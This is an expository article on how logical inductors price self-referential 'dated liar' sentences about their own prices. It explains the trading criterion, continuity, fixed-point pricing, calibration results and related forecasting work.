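# How logical inductors price self-referential sentences

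## Sentences about one's own probability, and a market that prices them

A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every sentence of a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises those numbers each day while a slower process supplies proved theorems. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues introduced the idea in *Logical Induction* (2016) as an account of sensible degrees of belief about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They treat each number as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 0.75 means that the share costs 75 cents, and it can be read as a probability. An algorithm counts as a logical inductor if no quickly computed betting strategy can win unlimited money from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

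Arithmetic can describe computations, including the algorithm itself, so some of the sentences the algorithm must price are about its own prices. One example is "the price of this sentence today is below 80 cents". If the price is 60 cents, the sentence is true and a share in it is worth a dollar, but if the price is 90 cents, the sentence is false and the share is worth nothing. A bettor therefore seems able to take money from the market at any price.

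### The liar and its probabilistic form

The puzzle descends from the liar paradox, which concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) shows that calling the sentence either true or not true leads to a contradiction. If it is true, then things are as it states, so it is not true. If it is not true, then things are again as it states, so it is true.

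Arithmetic has no word for "this", and its formulas are only about numbers. Logicians get round the limitation with Gödel coding, which gives each formula a number that serves as a name for it, much as quotation marks do in English. A property of sentences then becomes a property of numbers. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula F(x) of arithmetic there is a sentence ψ for which the theory proves

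ψ ↔ F(code of ψ).

The construction takes a formula with a blank in it and writes the formula's own code number into the blank. This operation is mechanical, so arithmetic can express it. Let B(x) be the formula "the sentence produced by writing x into the blank of the formula with code x has property F", and let b be the code of B. Then B(b) states that the sentence produced by writing b into the blank of B has property F, and that sentence is B(b) itself. Strictly speaking, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, such a sentence does not refer to itself. It is provably equivalent to a claim about its own code, which is as good for mathematical purposes.

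When F concerns truth, the lemma does real damage. Alfred Tarski showed that a theory of arithmetic becomes inconsistent if it contains a truth predicate T together with every sentence of the form "φ if and only if T holds of the code of φ", because the lemma then produces the liar. Prices are a different matter. They come out of an algorithm, and arithmetic can express what an algorithm outputs, so "the price of the sentence with code x on day n is less than p" is an ordinary formula that needs no new vocabulary. Write P_n(φ) for the price of the sentence φ on day n. For each day n and each rational number p strictly between 0 and 1, the lemma yields a sentence χ_n for which the theory proves

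χ_n ↔ P_n(χ_n) < p.

Here χ_n is called a dated liar, and p is its threshold. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter presentation of the framework, uses the recursion theorem, a close relative of the lemma, to construct the self-referential sentences. Much of epistemic logic would instead add special operators for belief.

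Unlike the liar itself, a dated liar has a definite truth value. Anyone with enough computing power can find it by running the algorithm up to day n and comparing the sentence's price that day with p. The sentence doesn't threaten the consistency of arithmetic, but which probability a reasoner should give it on day n remains an open question.

### Why no credence fits

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) discusses the sentence "The probability of this sentence is less than 1/2", which causes trouble for two principles that seem harmless. The first is coherence, which requires credences (degrees of belief) to obey the axioms of probability, so that theorems receive 1 and provably equivalent sentences receive the same number. The second is certainty about one's own credence. A reasoner whose credence in a sentence is below 1/2 gives probability 1 to the claim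 that this credence is below 1/2, and a reasoner whose credence is 1/2 or more gives that claim probability 0.

Suppose the reasoner's credence in the sentence is 0.3. Then the reasoner is certain that this credence is below 1/2. The sentence is provably equivalent to that claim, so coherence requires a credence of 1, which contradicts the 0.3. If the credence is instead 0.7, or exactly 1/2, the reasoner is certain that it is not below 1/2, so coherence requires a credence of 0, which is again a contradiction. The same problem arises for any threshold p between 0 and 1, because a credence below p has to be 1 and a credence of p or more has to be 0.

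Half of the principle about one's own credence already leads to a contradiction if the reasoner is also certain of that half. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the rule that whoever is certain of a sentence is certain of being certain of it. Let λ be a sentence provably equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1". The equivalence is a theorem, so the reasoner is certain that if λ has probability 1, then λ is false. Suppose λ does have probability 1. By the rule, the reasoner is certain that it does, and so is certain that λ is false. A coherent reasoner cannot be certain of both a sentence and its negation, so λ does not have probability 1. This is what λ states, so λ is proved. But theorems receive probability 1, so λ has probability 1, which is a contradiction. The last step assumes that the reasoner is certain of the rule, because the proof of λ uses it. The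 argument therefore does not exclude a reasoner who obeys the rule without being certain of it.

Campbell-Moore reports that Michael Caie used the clash in 2013 as a prima facie argument against probabilism, the doctrine that rational credences obey the probability axioms. Campbell-Moore keeps probabilism and reformulates introspection using a truth predicate. Paul Christiano and co-authors weaken introspection so that it covers only claims that place a probability inside an open interval.

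Campbell-Moore gives two reasons against dismissing such sentences as a logician's toy that a well-designed language would leave out. First, a language that can express "Annie is certain that Billy has some non-extremal degrees of belief" has to quantify over sentences and their probabilities, and with arithmetic in the background that is enough for the diagonal lemma. Second, self-reference can arise by accident. A candidate for Prime Minister might declare that he has no high credence in anything the next Prime Minister says today, without knowing that he will be the next Prime Minister. A logical inductor cannot leave out the dated liars, because they are sentences of arithmetic and it has to price all of those.

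The case analysis, however, requires more than any computing reasoner can achieve. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating any digits. Exact coherence is therefore logical omniscience. A reasoner that has to calculate can at best approach it, and may also be slightly unsure what its own credences are. The contradiction depends on both coherence and self-knowledge being exact, so a reasoner that has them only approximately might have some room to avoid it. Determining how much room requires a standard of good reasoning that is weaker than omniscience but still constrains the credences.

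### The logical induction criterion

The market of Garrabrant and colleagues supplies such a standard. It is a computable sequence of daily price lists, each giving every sentence a rational price between 0 and 1. It runs alongside a deductive process, a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences D_1, D_2, D_3 and so on, each containing the one before. We can think of D_n as the theorems known by day n. In the paper's standard example, D_n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the natural numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

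The value of a portfolio of shares on day n depends on which outcomes are still possible. A world is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. The worlds that count on day n are those that make everything in D_n true and respect the connectives "and", "or" and "not". This test is weak enough that, before the theorem "1 + 1 = 2" appears in the deductive process, some of the worlds that pass make it false, because no connective links it to anything already known. As theorems accumulate, more worlds are ruled out. For a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the worlds that are never ruled out are exactly those consistent with the theory.

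A trader is a strategy that specifies, for each day, how many shares to buy or sell in finitely many sentences. These quantities may depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but the dependence must be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price produces only a tiny change in the order. In practice, the quantities are expressions built from prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division whose divisor is always at least 1. Every purchase and sale takes place at the current price. For instance, buying 3 shares of φ at 40 cents each and selling 2 shares of ψ at 30 cents each costs a net 60 cents. A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write down its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n, so the time allowed grows from day to day, but not exponentially.

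A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth, taken over every day and every world still consistent with the deductive process on that day, is bounded below but not above. Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share daily, and the deductive process outputs the sentence on day 20. On day 19 the trader holds 19 shares and, in a world where the sentence is false, has lost $9.50, which is the most it can ever lose. From day 20 on, each share is worth a dollar in every remaining world, so the trader's net worth grows by 50 cents a day without limit.

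A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to the deductive process. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their proof relies on continuity, which guarantees that stable prices exist even though prices and trades depend on each other.

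The criterion loosens an older test of rationality. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a rational person's betting odds should not allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the person money whatever happens. This test is too strict for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knows one theorem the bettor does not can construct such bets. Garrabrant and co-authors consider only bookmakers who work in polynomial time, and they allow the bettor bounded losses.

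In a logical inductor, the prices of a sentence φ and its negation sum to 1 in the limit, though not necessarily on any single day, because a trader could otherwise profit from arbitrage. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and its negation 50. A trader who buys one share of each pays 90 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true in every world that respects "not", so the pair is worth a dollar in all of them, and the trader has a certain profit of 10 cents even if nobody ever proves or refutes φ. A continuous version of this trader buys g shares of each sentence every day, where g is the amount by which the two prices together fall short of 1. It makes g on each pair, for a profit of g², which is one cent when the shortfall is 0.1. If the shortfall reached 0.1 on infinitely many days, the trader's profit would grow without limit and it would never have risked a loss, so the market would not be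 a logical inductor. The same holds for any other fixed shortfall. When the prices sum to more than 1, a trader can profit in the same way by selling both sentences.

A trader sometimes has to wait for a theorem to be proved before making a profit, and the theorem need not be one of the sentences the trader holds shares in. Garrabrant and colleagues describe two sentences φ and ψ, neither of them provable, whose disjunction "φ or ψ" is provable. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of five dollars. Once the disjunction is proved, at least one of the two sentences is true in every remaining world, so the portfolio is worth at least ten dollars.

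### Smoothed tests

Many useful strategies take the form "buy if the price is below 80 cents". A trader cannot follow that rule literally, because the order would jump from one share to none as the price crossed the line, and a jump is not continuous. The substitute is the continuous indicator, a yes-or-no test with its jump stretched into a ramp of width δ, where δ is a small positive rational number. For the test "x is greater than y", the indicator Ind_δ(x > y) takes these values:

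- 0, if x ≤ y
- (x − y)/δ, if y < x ≤ y + δ
- 1, if x > y + δ

With y = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, Ind_δ(x > y) is 0 at a price of x = 0.79, 0.03/0.1 = 0.3 at 0.83, and 1 at 0.95. The indicator is positive only when x exceeds y, but it is small when x is just above y. Its counterpart Ind_δ(x < y) works the same way below y, so with the same numbers it is 0.3 at a price of 0.77.

The dated liar χ_n is true exactly when its price on day n is below a threshold, but traders can bet on it only with ramps, which change continuously with the price. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the price on day n is 0.7999. Then χ_n is true and a share pays a full dollar, yet a trader who buys Ind_0.1(P_n(χ_n) < 0.8) shares gets only a thousandth of a share. A narrower ramp would give a larger order at that price, but every ramp has some width, so the order still approaches zero as the price rises to the threshold.

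### Sequences, and equality in the long run

To exploit a market, a trader must be able to make unlimited gains, which is impossible from a single mispriced sentence on a single day. The criterion therefore doesn't constrain the price of any single dated liar. On day 7, a logical inductor may price χ_7 at 0.1 or at 0.99 without violating the criterion. Traders can exploit mistakes that follow a pattern, so the theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues are mostly about sequences of sentences φ_1, φ_2, …, where φ_n is priced on day n. The sequence must be efficiently computable, meaning that a program can write down φ_n in time polynomial in n, though finding out whether φ_n is true may take far longer.

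"Logical Induction" gives the example of a program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof exists and the running time grows very fast. Each sentence "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down and can be proved by running the program, though the proof may arrive long after day n. A logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n still tends to 1. If it fell below 0.9 infinitely often, a trader could buy a share on one such day, wait for the proof, make at least 10 cents, and repeat.

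For most sequences, pairing sentence n with day n is a convention, and *Logical Induction* notes that a different polynomial schedule would work equally well. For the dated liars, the pairing is built into the sentences, because χ_n refers only to its price on day n.

Two sequences of numbers x_n and y_n are asymptotically equal, written x_n ≈ y_n, if the difference x_n − y_n tends to 0. This means that for any margin, such as 0.01, there is a day after which they never differ by more than that margin. For example, 0.8 + 1/n is asymptotically equal to the constant 0.8, and is within 0.01 of it from day 100 on. A sequence that equals 0.8 on most days but jumps to 0.9 every thousandth day is not asymptotically equal to 0.8, because the jumps never stop. The definition does not limit how long convergence takes, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm ultimately impractical, partly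 because its convergence bounds are poor.

"Logical Induction" proves that P_n(χ_n) ≈ p for the dated liars, meaning that the price of χ_n on day n tends to the threshold p as n grows. The price of any one dated liar, however, converges to 1 or 0 as the days go on, because the deductive process eventually works out what the price on day n was and so proves or refutes χ_n.

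## How continuous trading makes a stable price possible

Orders and prices in this market depend on each other, and for a liar sentence about its own price on a given day, the price also determines whether the sentence is true. Garrabrant and colleagues make a stable price possible by requiring orders to vary continuously with prices.

### A trader who wins at every price

Suppose a trader in the dated liar χ_n, with threshold 0.5, buys one share if the price is below 50 cents and sells one share if it is 50 cents or more. A price clears the market if the trader neither buys nor sells at it. No price does so here, because the trader switches from buying one share to selling one at 50 cents, without passing through zero.

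The trader also makes money whatever the price is. At 30 cents, it buys a share that pays a dollar and gains 70 cents. At 60 cents, it sells a worthless share and keeps the 60 cents. Its smallest gain is 50 cents, when the price is exactly 50 cents. If such a trader waited for the deductive process to settle each share before trading the next, it would risk little at any time and gain at least 50 cents a round. It would exploit every market, so if the definition of a trader allowed such jumps, there would be no logical inductors.

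### Finding a price for one sentence

Suppose the trader deals in only one sentence, and the number of shares it orders, T(x), is a continuous function of the price x, with sales counted as negative. If T is positive at some prices and negative at others, it must be zero at some price in between, and that price clears the market. If T is positive everywhere, the market can set the price at 1, because a buyer who pays a dollar for a share worth at most a dollar cannot gain. If T is negative everywhere, the market can set the price at 0, because a seller who receives nothing cannot gain.

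Vovk, Takemura and Shafer's *Defensive Forecasting* uses this rule in a game about predicting yes-or-no events. A sceptic announces a continuous betting strategy, a forecaster then announces a probability, and the event happens or doesn't. By following the rule, the forecaster ensures that the sceptic's capital never rises, even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. To find the zero, the forecaster repeatedly halves the interval from 0 to 1, keeping the half in which the order changes sign.

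### Many sentences at once

A logical inductor has to set its prices together rather than one at a time, because an order for one sentence may depend on the price of another. For example, the arbitrage trader compares the price of φ with the price of its negation, so moving the price of φ until the order for φ vanishes may create an order for the negation.

Garrabrant and colleagues instead define a map that adjusts all the prices together. Let V be a list of prices for the sentences in which the trader deals that day, and let T_φ(V) be the number of shares of φ it orders at those prices. The map replaces the price V(φ) of each sentence by

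max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T_φ(V))).

The new price is the old price plus the amount demanded, cut off at 0 and 1. The price of φ rises if the trader would buy it and falls if the trader would sell it. *Logical Induction* acknowledges that adding a number of shares to a price in dollars is odd, but the argument needs only the sign of the order.

If the trader deals in k sentences, a price list is a point in a k-dimensional cube, with each coordinate between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed point theorem states that every continuous map from such a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The price-adjustment map is continuous because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, and the cut-off keeps the adjusted prices inside the cube. The map therefore leaves at least one price list unchanged.

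At that list the trader cannot profit. If it orders nothing in φ, it gains nothing from φ. If it buys φ and the price nevertheless stays put, the cut-off must have stopped the price from rising, so the price is already 1. Likewise, if it sells φ, the price is already 0. Let W(φ) be 1 if φ is true in a world W and 0 if it is false. The trader's profit in W is the sum, over all the sentences it trades, of

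(W(φ) − V(φ)) · T_φ(V),

and every term is zero or negative. The argument covers every assignment of true and false to the sentences, including assignments that contradict known theorems.

Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one such list of prices, but there may be more than one. If one trader buys a sentence only below 30 cents and another sells it only above 60, every price from 30 to 60 cents clears the market.

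### From one trader to all of them

The fixed point may have irrational coordinates, and Brouwer's theorem doesn't show how to find it. The algorithm instead looks for rational prices at which the trader gains at most 2^−n dollars on day n in any world. Only the truth values of the traded sentences matter, so there are finitely many cases, and the largest gain among them varies continuously with the prices. That gain is at most zero at the fixed point, so it stays below 2^−n at all price lists close enough to the fixed point. Some of those lists are rational, so suitable prices exist. The algorithm goes through all finite lists of rational prices, computes the gain in each case, and stops at the first list that meets the bound. Over all days, the trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, so it does not exploit the market.

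That defeats a single trader, but the criterion requires protection against every efficiently computable one, so Garrabrant and colleagues combine them all into one trader. A program can list all efficient traders by pairing each possible program with each polynomial time limit and treating a program that overruns its limit as placing no order. The combination includes each trader once for each whole-dollar budget b, with its orders scaled down so that it cannot lose more than b dollars in any world still possible. The copy of the kth trader with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b), so the combined trader can lose at most two dollars.

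If some efficient trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted copies would too. The combined trader would then also exploit the market, because it would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and lose at most two dollars on the rest. But the algorithm chooses prices so that the combined trader can never gain more than a dollar, so no efficient trader exploits the market. The combined trader need not be efficient itself, and the search through price lists is too slow to be practical.

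### A worked case

Suppose only one trader trades the dated liar χ_n with threshold 0.8. It buys Ind_0.1(P_n(χ_n) < 0.8) shares and sells Ind_0.1(P_n(χ_n) > 0.8) shares. At a price x below 0.7, it buys one share. Between 0.7 and 0.9, its net order is (0.8 − x)/0.1 shares, and above 0.9 it sells one share.

| Price x | Net order | Price plus order | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | 1.30 | 1 |
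| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | −1 | −0.05 | 0 |

The only fixed point is 0.8. At any price below 0.8 the trader buys, and while it is buying, the price is fixed only at 1, which is not below 0.8. At any price above 0.8 the trader sells, and the price is then fixed only at 0, which is not above 0.8.

Applying the map repeatedly would not find this price. Starting from 0.79, the price moves to 0.89, then to 0, then to 1, and then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The map is used to prove that a stable price exists, but the algorithm needs the search to find one.

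On day 10 the search accepts any price at which the trader gains at most 2^−10 dollars, or about a tenth of a cent. The trader buys a small fraction of a share at a price slightly below 0.8, gaining if χ_10 is true, and sells a small fraction at a price slightly above 0.8, gaining if χ_10 is false. The gains stay within the limit for prices from about 0.7995 to 0.8001. If the search reaches 0.7999 first, χ_10 is true, and if it reaches 0.8 first, χ_10 is false. With one trader, the truth of the sentence thus depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the rational numbers. The real algorithm handles a mixture of many traders, whose stable price on a given day may be elsewhere, although it tends to the threshold as the days go on.

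### The price comes before the truth

The algorithm sets the price without first determining whether χ_n is true, which would be circular because it requires computing the price. On day n, the combined trader supplies its orders as a formula in which the day's prices are unknowns. The algorithm then searches for prices at which these orders gain almost nothing, whether χ_n is true or false. The price it finds for χ_n is either below the threshold or not, and this determines whether χ_n is true. Known theorems affect the price only through the traders, for instance by ruling out worlds when the algorithm enforces the traders' budgets.

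The algorithm chooses prices that protect the market against losses whether a sentence is true or false. This matters for a dated liar because its price determines its truth value. Suppose the algorithm considered only the case where χ_n is true. A price of 0.9 could then seem safe, since a trader who sells χ_n at that price would lose 10 cents. But setting the price at 0.9 makes χ_n false, so the seller keeps 90 cents.

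This order of events is part of the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues built. The criterion does not specify how a market arrives at its prices.

### Is continuity ad hoc?

A critic may suspect that continuity is required only to keep the paradox out. There is some ground for this, since Garrabrant and colleagues write that they required continuous strategies "for precisely this purpose", meaning to make Brouwer's theorem apply. The restriction also doesn't follow from the limits on computing time. Prices are rational numbers that the algorithm writes out in full, so comparing one with 0.5 takes very little computation. The trader who wins at every price is therefore efficient, and only the continuity requirement excludes it.

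Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the restriction as finite-precision access to prices, meaning that a small enough shift in price doesn't change what a trader does. This is approximate, because a ramp does respond slightly to small shifts. With a ramp of width 0.1, a shift of a tenth of a cent changes the order by at most a hundredth of a share. The restriction sets no fixed limit on precision for all traders, since a trader may use a narrower ramp every day, such as one of width 2^−n on day n. The smoothing applies only to orders, so the market still has to price the dated liar with its sharp threshold.

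The same obstacle arises in forecasting, even without self-referential sentences. Dawid described a sequence of events in which each event happens exactly when the forecast for it is below 0.5. No forecaster who announces definite probabilities can be calibrated on this sequence, where calibration means roughly that events forecast at 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time. Vovk and colleagues show that their forecasts for the sequence tend to 0.5, and that an observer who measures the forecasts with finite precision detects no bias. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) likewise replaces the sharp test of calibration with a smoothed one, which a forecaster can pass even if the forecast is revealed before the outcome is chosen. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) credits the continuous method essentially to Leonid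 Levin's work of 1976.

These precedents suggest that little is lost by requiring traders to be continuous. The standard betting strategies behind several key laws of probability are continuous, and Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of classical probability theory leads to a continuous strategy. But the precedents don't show that a sensible bettor ought to be continuous, because the forecasters smoothed their tests for much the same reason that logical induction restricts its traders.

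A better reply is that the critic has no stricter standard to offer. The trader at the start of this section makes at least 50 cents at any price, so no market could satisfy a criterion that admitted that trader, however well the market reasoned. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that something like continuity is "strictly necessary" for a market to have accurate beliefs about itself. The critic is right about the motive, and finite precision is best read as an interpretation of the restriction rather than an independent argument for it.

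### Other ways to soften the jump

"Something like continuity" allows variants, and Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a few without developing them. In one, a trader may accept a range of orders at a given price, as long as the range has no gaps and includes the limits of the orders at nearby prices. The jumping trader would then buy one share below 50 cents, sell one above, and at exactly 50 cents accept any order in between, including none. *Market Logic I*, an essay that sketches a market of this type, relies on Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to set-valued maps. The essay points out that a trader can now follow a threshold rule exactly, provided that its behaviour at the threshold is left indeterminate. With the dated liar, this means the trader misses a profit, because at exactly 50 cents χ_n is false and a seller would gain, but the market sets the trader's order to zero.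 Approximate prices are also no longer enough, because at 49.99 cents the trader still buys a whole share.

In another variant, traders can't see the prices but can draw random truth values, which come up "true" with probability equal to the price. Suppose a trader makes one draw for χ_n, buys a share if it comes up false and sells one if it comes up true. At price x its average order is (1 − x) − x = 1 − 2x shares, which is continuous in x and equals zero at x = 0.5. More draws improve the trader's estimate of the price but never make it exact. For this variant, Garrabrant and colleagues would require only that such traders almost surely fail to exploit the market. They also mention traders who get prices on request from an oracle and return plain orders instead of formulas.

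Randomizing the prices does not stop the jumping trader from profiting. The truth of a dated liar depends on the price actually drawn, and the trader sees that price, so he still makes at least 50 cents. Vovk shows that a forecaster who chooses at random between two very close forecasts can withstand bettors whose strategies jump, but in his game the outcome is fixed before the random choice. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) explains that this order matters because, if the forecast actually drawn were known in advance, some choice of outcomes would spoil the calibration.

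## How often the sentences are true, and whether the prices are calibrated

A late dated liar with a threshold of 0.8 costs about 80 cents on the day it refers to. Once the deductive process has settled what that day's price was, a share is worth either a dollar or nothing.

If 0.8 is a good probability for such sentences, about 80 percent of them should be true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove something close to this, with one qualification about the long run and another about which tests the prices can pass.

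### The share of true sentences

Take a sequence of sentences φ_1, φ_2, … and let t_i be 1 if φ_i is provable and 0 if it is refutable. Give each day i a weight w_i between 0 and 1. The bias up to day n is the weighted average error of the prices:

(w_1·(P_1(φ_1) − t_1) + … + w_n·(P_n(φ_n) − t_n)) / (w_1 + … + w_n).

The weights select the days to examine. For example, weights of 1 on even days and 0 on odd days give the bias on even days. The weights may depend on the prices, but only continuously, as a trader's orders do. They must also add up to infinity, so that there are always more days to examine.

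The Recurring Unbiasedness theorem covers every efficiently computable sequence of sentences, each of which the theory can prove or refute. For every permitted weighting, the bias has 0 as a limit point, meaning it comes within any given margin of 0 on infinitely many days. If the bias converges, its limit is therefore 0.

Dated liars meet the conditions, because running the algorithm settles each of them. With every weight set to 1, the bias is the average price minus the share of true sentences. The price tends to p, so the average price does too, and p must be a limit point of the share of true sentences. For a threshold of 0.8, this means that for infinitely many days n, between 79 and 81 percent of χ_1, …, χ_n are true.

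This is weaker than convergence to 0.8. Suppose that 70 percent of the first 1,000 sentences are true and that the next 2,000 are all true. The share of true sentences on day 3,000 is then 90 percent. If the next 857 are all false, the share falls back to 70 percent. It could swing forever, in longer and longer runs, and pass through 80 percent each time. Recurring Unbiasedness alone doesn't rule out such swings.

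The theorem guarantees no more because a sensible reasoner can look badly calibrated for long periods. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a block are all true if a certain very late digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot predict the digit should give each sentence a probability of one half. But each block contains about 90 percent of all the sentences up to its end, so the share of true sentences so far is at least 0.9 after a true block and at most about 0.1 after a false one. If true and false blocks keep appearing, that share is close to the reasoner's 50 percent only briefly, as it moves between high and low values.

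### How a lasting bias becomes a profit

The proof of Recurring Unbiasedness shows which errors a trader can exploit. Suppose that from some day on the bias stayed below −2ε, for some small positive number ε, so that the sentences were true more often than their prices indicated. A trader could start on day k and buy ε/(k + 1) shares a day, multiplied by that day's weight, until it had bought one share in total. The bias also reflects the days before k, when this trader bought nothing, but its orders are small enough that those days and cutting the last order short together reduce its gain by at most ε. The trader therefore gains at least 2ε − ε = ε on its one share.

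A trader can run such programmes one after another, waiting each time for the deductive process to settle the old shares. Its gains would grow without limit while it never had much at risk, so the market would not be a logical inductor. The same argument, with selling instead of buying, rules out a bias that stays above 2ε. The bias therefore cannot stay at least a fixed distance from 0 on either side. It also cannot keep crossing 0 without coming close to it, because one more day changes a long average very little.

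A trader can't exploit a bias that comes and goes unpredictably, so the blocks of sentences about π do not make the market exploitable. A second theorem, Unbiasedness From Feedback, covers the case where feedback is prompt. If the selected days are so far apart that a computer can find out whether one selected sentence is true before the next selected day, the bias on those days converges to 0.

Dated liars allow a selection of this kind. If settling χ_7 takes a million steps of computation, the next selected day can be day 1,000,000, and the one after that can come after χ_1,000,000 is settled. The share of true sentences among those selected converges to p. But the algorithm is so slow that the selected days are extremely sparse, and the theorem does not show whether the share of true sentences among all the dated liars converges.

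### Why the price cannot stay just below the threshold

Suppose the price of χ_n were always 0.8 − 2^−n. The prices would tend to 0.8, but every dated liar would be true. A trader could buy a share for about 80 cents, wait for the proof, gain about 20 cents, and start again. This trader buys at any price, so the continuity requirement doesn't hinder it.

Waiting for each share to settle before buying another keeps the trader from ever having more than about 80 cents at stake. If it bought a share every day, it could hold thousands of shares in unproved sentences, and until the proofs arrived, they could all be worthless in some world consistent with the theorems known so far. Its possible losses could then grow along with its gains, and it would not count as exploiting the market.

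Even if exactly 80 percent of the dated liars were true, a trader could profit from a predictable pattern. Suppose four true ones were always followed by one false one. The trader could buy on the first four days of each cycle and sell on the fifth, again with one unsettled share at a time, and gain about 20 cents on every purchase and 80 cents on every sale. Any efficiently computable selection of days is a permitted weighting, so no infinite selection of this kind can consist only of true dated liars or only of false ones.

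Traders can also weight days by a ramp function of the price. Let the weight on day n be Ind_δ(P_n(χ_n) < 0.8), which is positive only when the price is below 0.8 and χ_n is therefore true. On those days the price is more than 0.2 below the truth value of 1, so the bias under this weighting is always below −0.2 and never approaches 0. By Recurring Unbiasedness, this is possible only if the weights have a finite sum. Since the weight is 1 whenever the price is more than δ below 0.8, there can be only finitely many such days. The opposite ramp shows that the price is more than δ above 0.8 on only finitely many days, because χ_n is then false and the bias would be above 0.8. Since δ can be arbitrarily small, the price tends to 0.8.

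The ramp may also narrow from day to day. If its width is 2^−n on day n, then by the same argument the price is within 2^−n of the threshold on all but finitely many days. On day 1,000, that is a difference in the 302nd decimal place. We can't tell from the argument on which day the price starts to stay this close.

### A test that reads prices exactly

An auditor who has the exact prices can sort the dated liars by whether their price was below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, late sentences look like this:

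| Price on the day | Approximate price | Sentences that are true | Error in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | 0.8 | All | 0.2 too low |
| 0.8 or above | 0.8 | None | 0.8 too high |

Infinitely many of the sentences are true and infinitely many are false, because otherwise the share of true sentences would tend to 0 or 1. The pricing errors never shrink within either group, but they cancel when the groups are combined. If 80 of 100 sentences are true and each is priced at 0.8, the prices are too low by a total of 80 × 0.2 = 16 on the true sentences and too high by a total of 20 × 0.8 = 16 on the false ones.

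Traders cannot use the auditor's rule, because it jumps from 1 to 0 at the threshold. A continuous ramp matches the rule at most prices, but the market's prices are so close to the threshold that the ramp's weights have a finite sum. A trader who bets in proportion to those weights therefore makes only a bounded profit.

Any algorithm that outputs definite prices has its own dated liars and makes errors at least this large on them. No pricing method can pass the auditor's test, so failing it is not a reason to fault logical inductors in particular.

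### Forecasting against an adversary

Statisticians met the same obstacle in weather forecasting. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), proved that a coherent Bayesian is certain in advance that their forecasts will be well calibrated in the long run. This certainty comes from the forecaster's own prior distribution, so the forecasts may still be miscalibrated for the actual weather. Dawid doubted that any prior could be calibrated for every possible sequence of weather, but did not rule it out.

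*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) shows that no forecasting rule can be calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. Suppose that whenever the forecast is x, it rains with probability f(x), where f(x) never equals x. Oakes sets f(x) to x + 0.5 for forecasts up to 0.5 and to 1 − x for higher ones. Days with a forecast of 30 percent then have an 80 percent chance of rain, and days with a forecast of 70 percent have a 30 percent chance. For any forecast x used infinitely often, the frequency of rain tends to f(x) rather than x. The function f must be discontinuous, because a continuous one would have a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem, and a forecaster could always announce that point and be calibrated.

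In Dawid's example, also from 1985, each event happens exactly when its forecast is below one half, without any randomness. A dated liar with threshold 0.5 is the same example, except that the market is the forecaster and the diagonal lemma, rather than an adversary, makes the outcome depend on the forecast. Gordon Belot states the impossibility in a form that matches the auditor's test. A forecaster is high-low calibrated if it is calibrated both on the days when its forecasts are at least 0.5 and on the days when they are below 0.5. No forecasting system is high-low calibrated for every sequence of events.

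Vovk (2006), in *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, names two "cheats" that get around Dawid's example. One lets the forecaster randomize, and the other considers only continuous betting strategies.

### Randomized forecasts

Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), treat forecasting as a game against nature. For any forecaster who may not randomize, some sequence of outcomes makes the forecasts do poorly. They prove that a forecaster who may randomize can bring the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies arbitrarily close together. The random draw must stay hidden until the outcome is fixed, which is impossible for a market pricing a dated liar.

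Someone who only reads the market's prices can still use randomness. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (Kakade and Foster, 2008), a forecaster publishes definite forecasts, and each observer rounds them at random. A published forecast of 0.8606 becomes 0.87 with probability 0.06 and 0.86 otherwise, which keeps the average at 0.8606.

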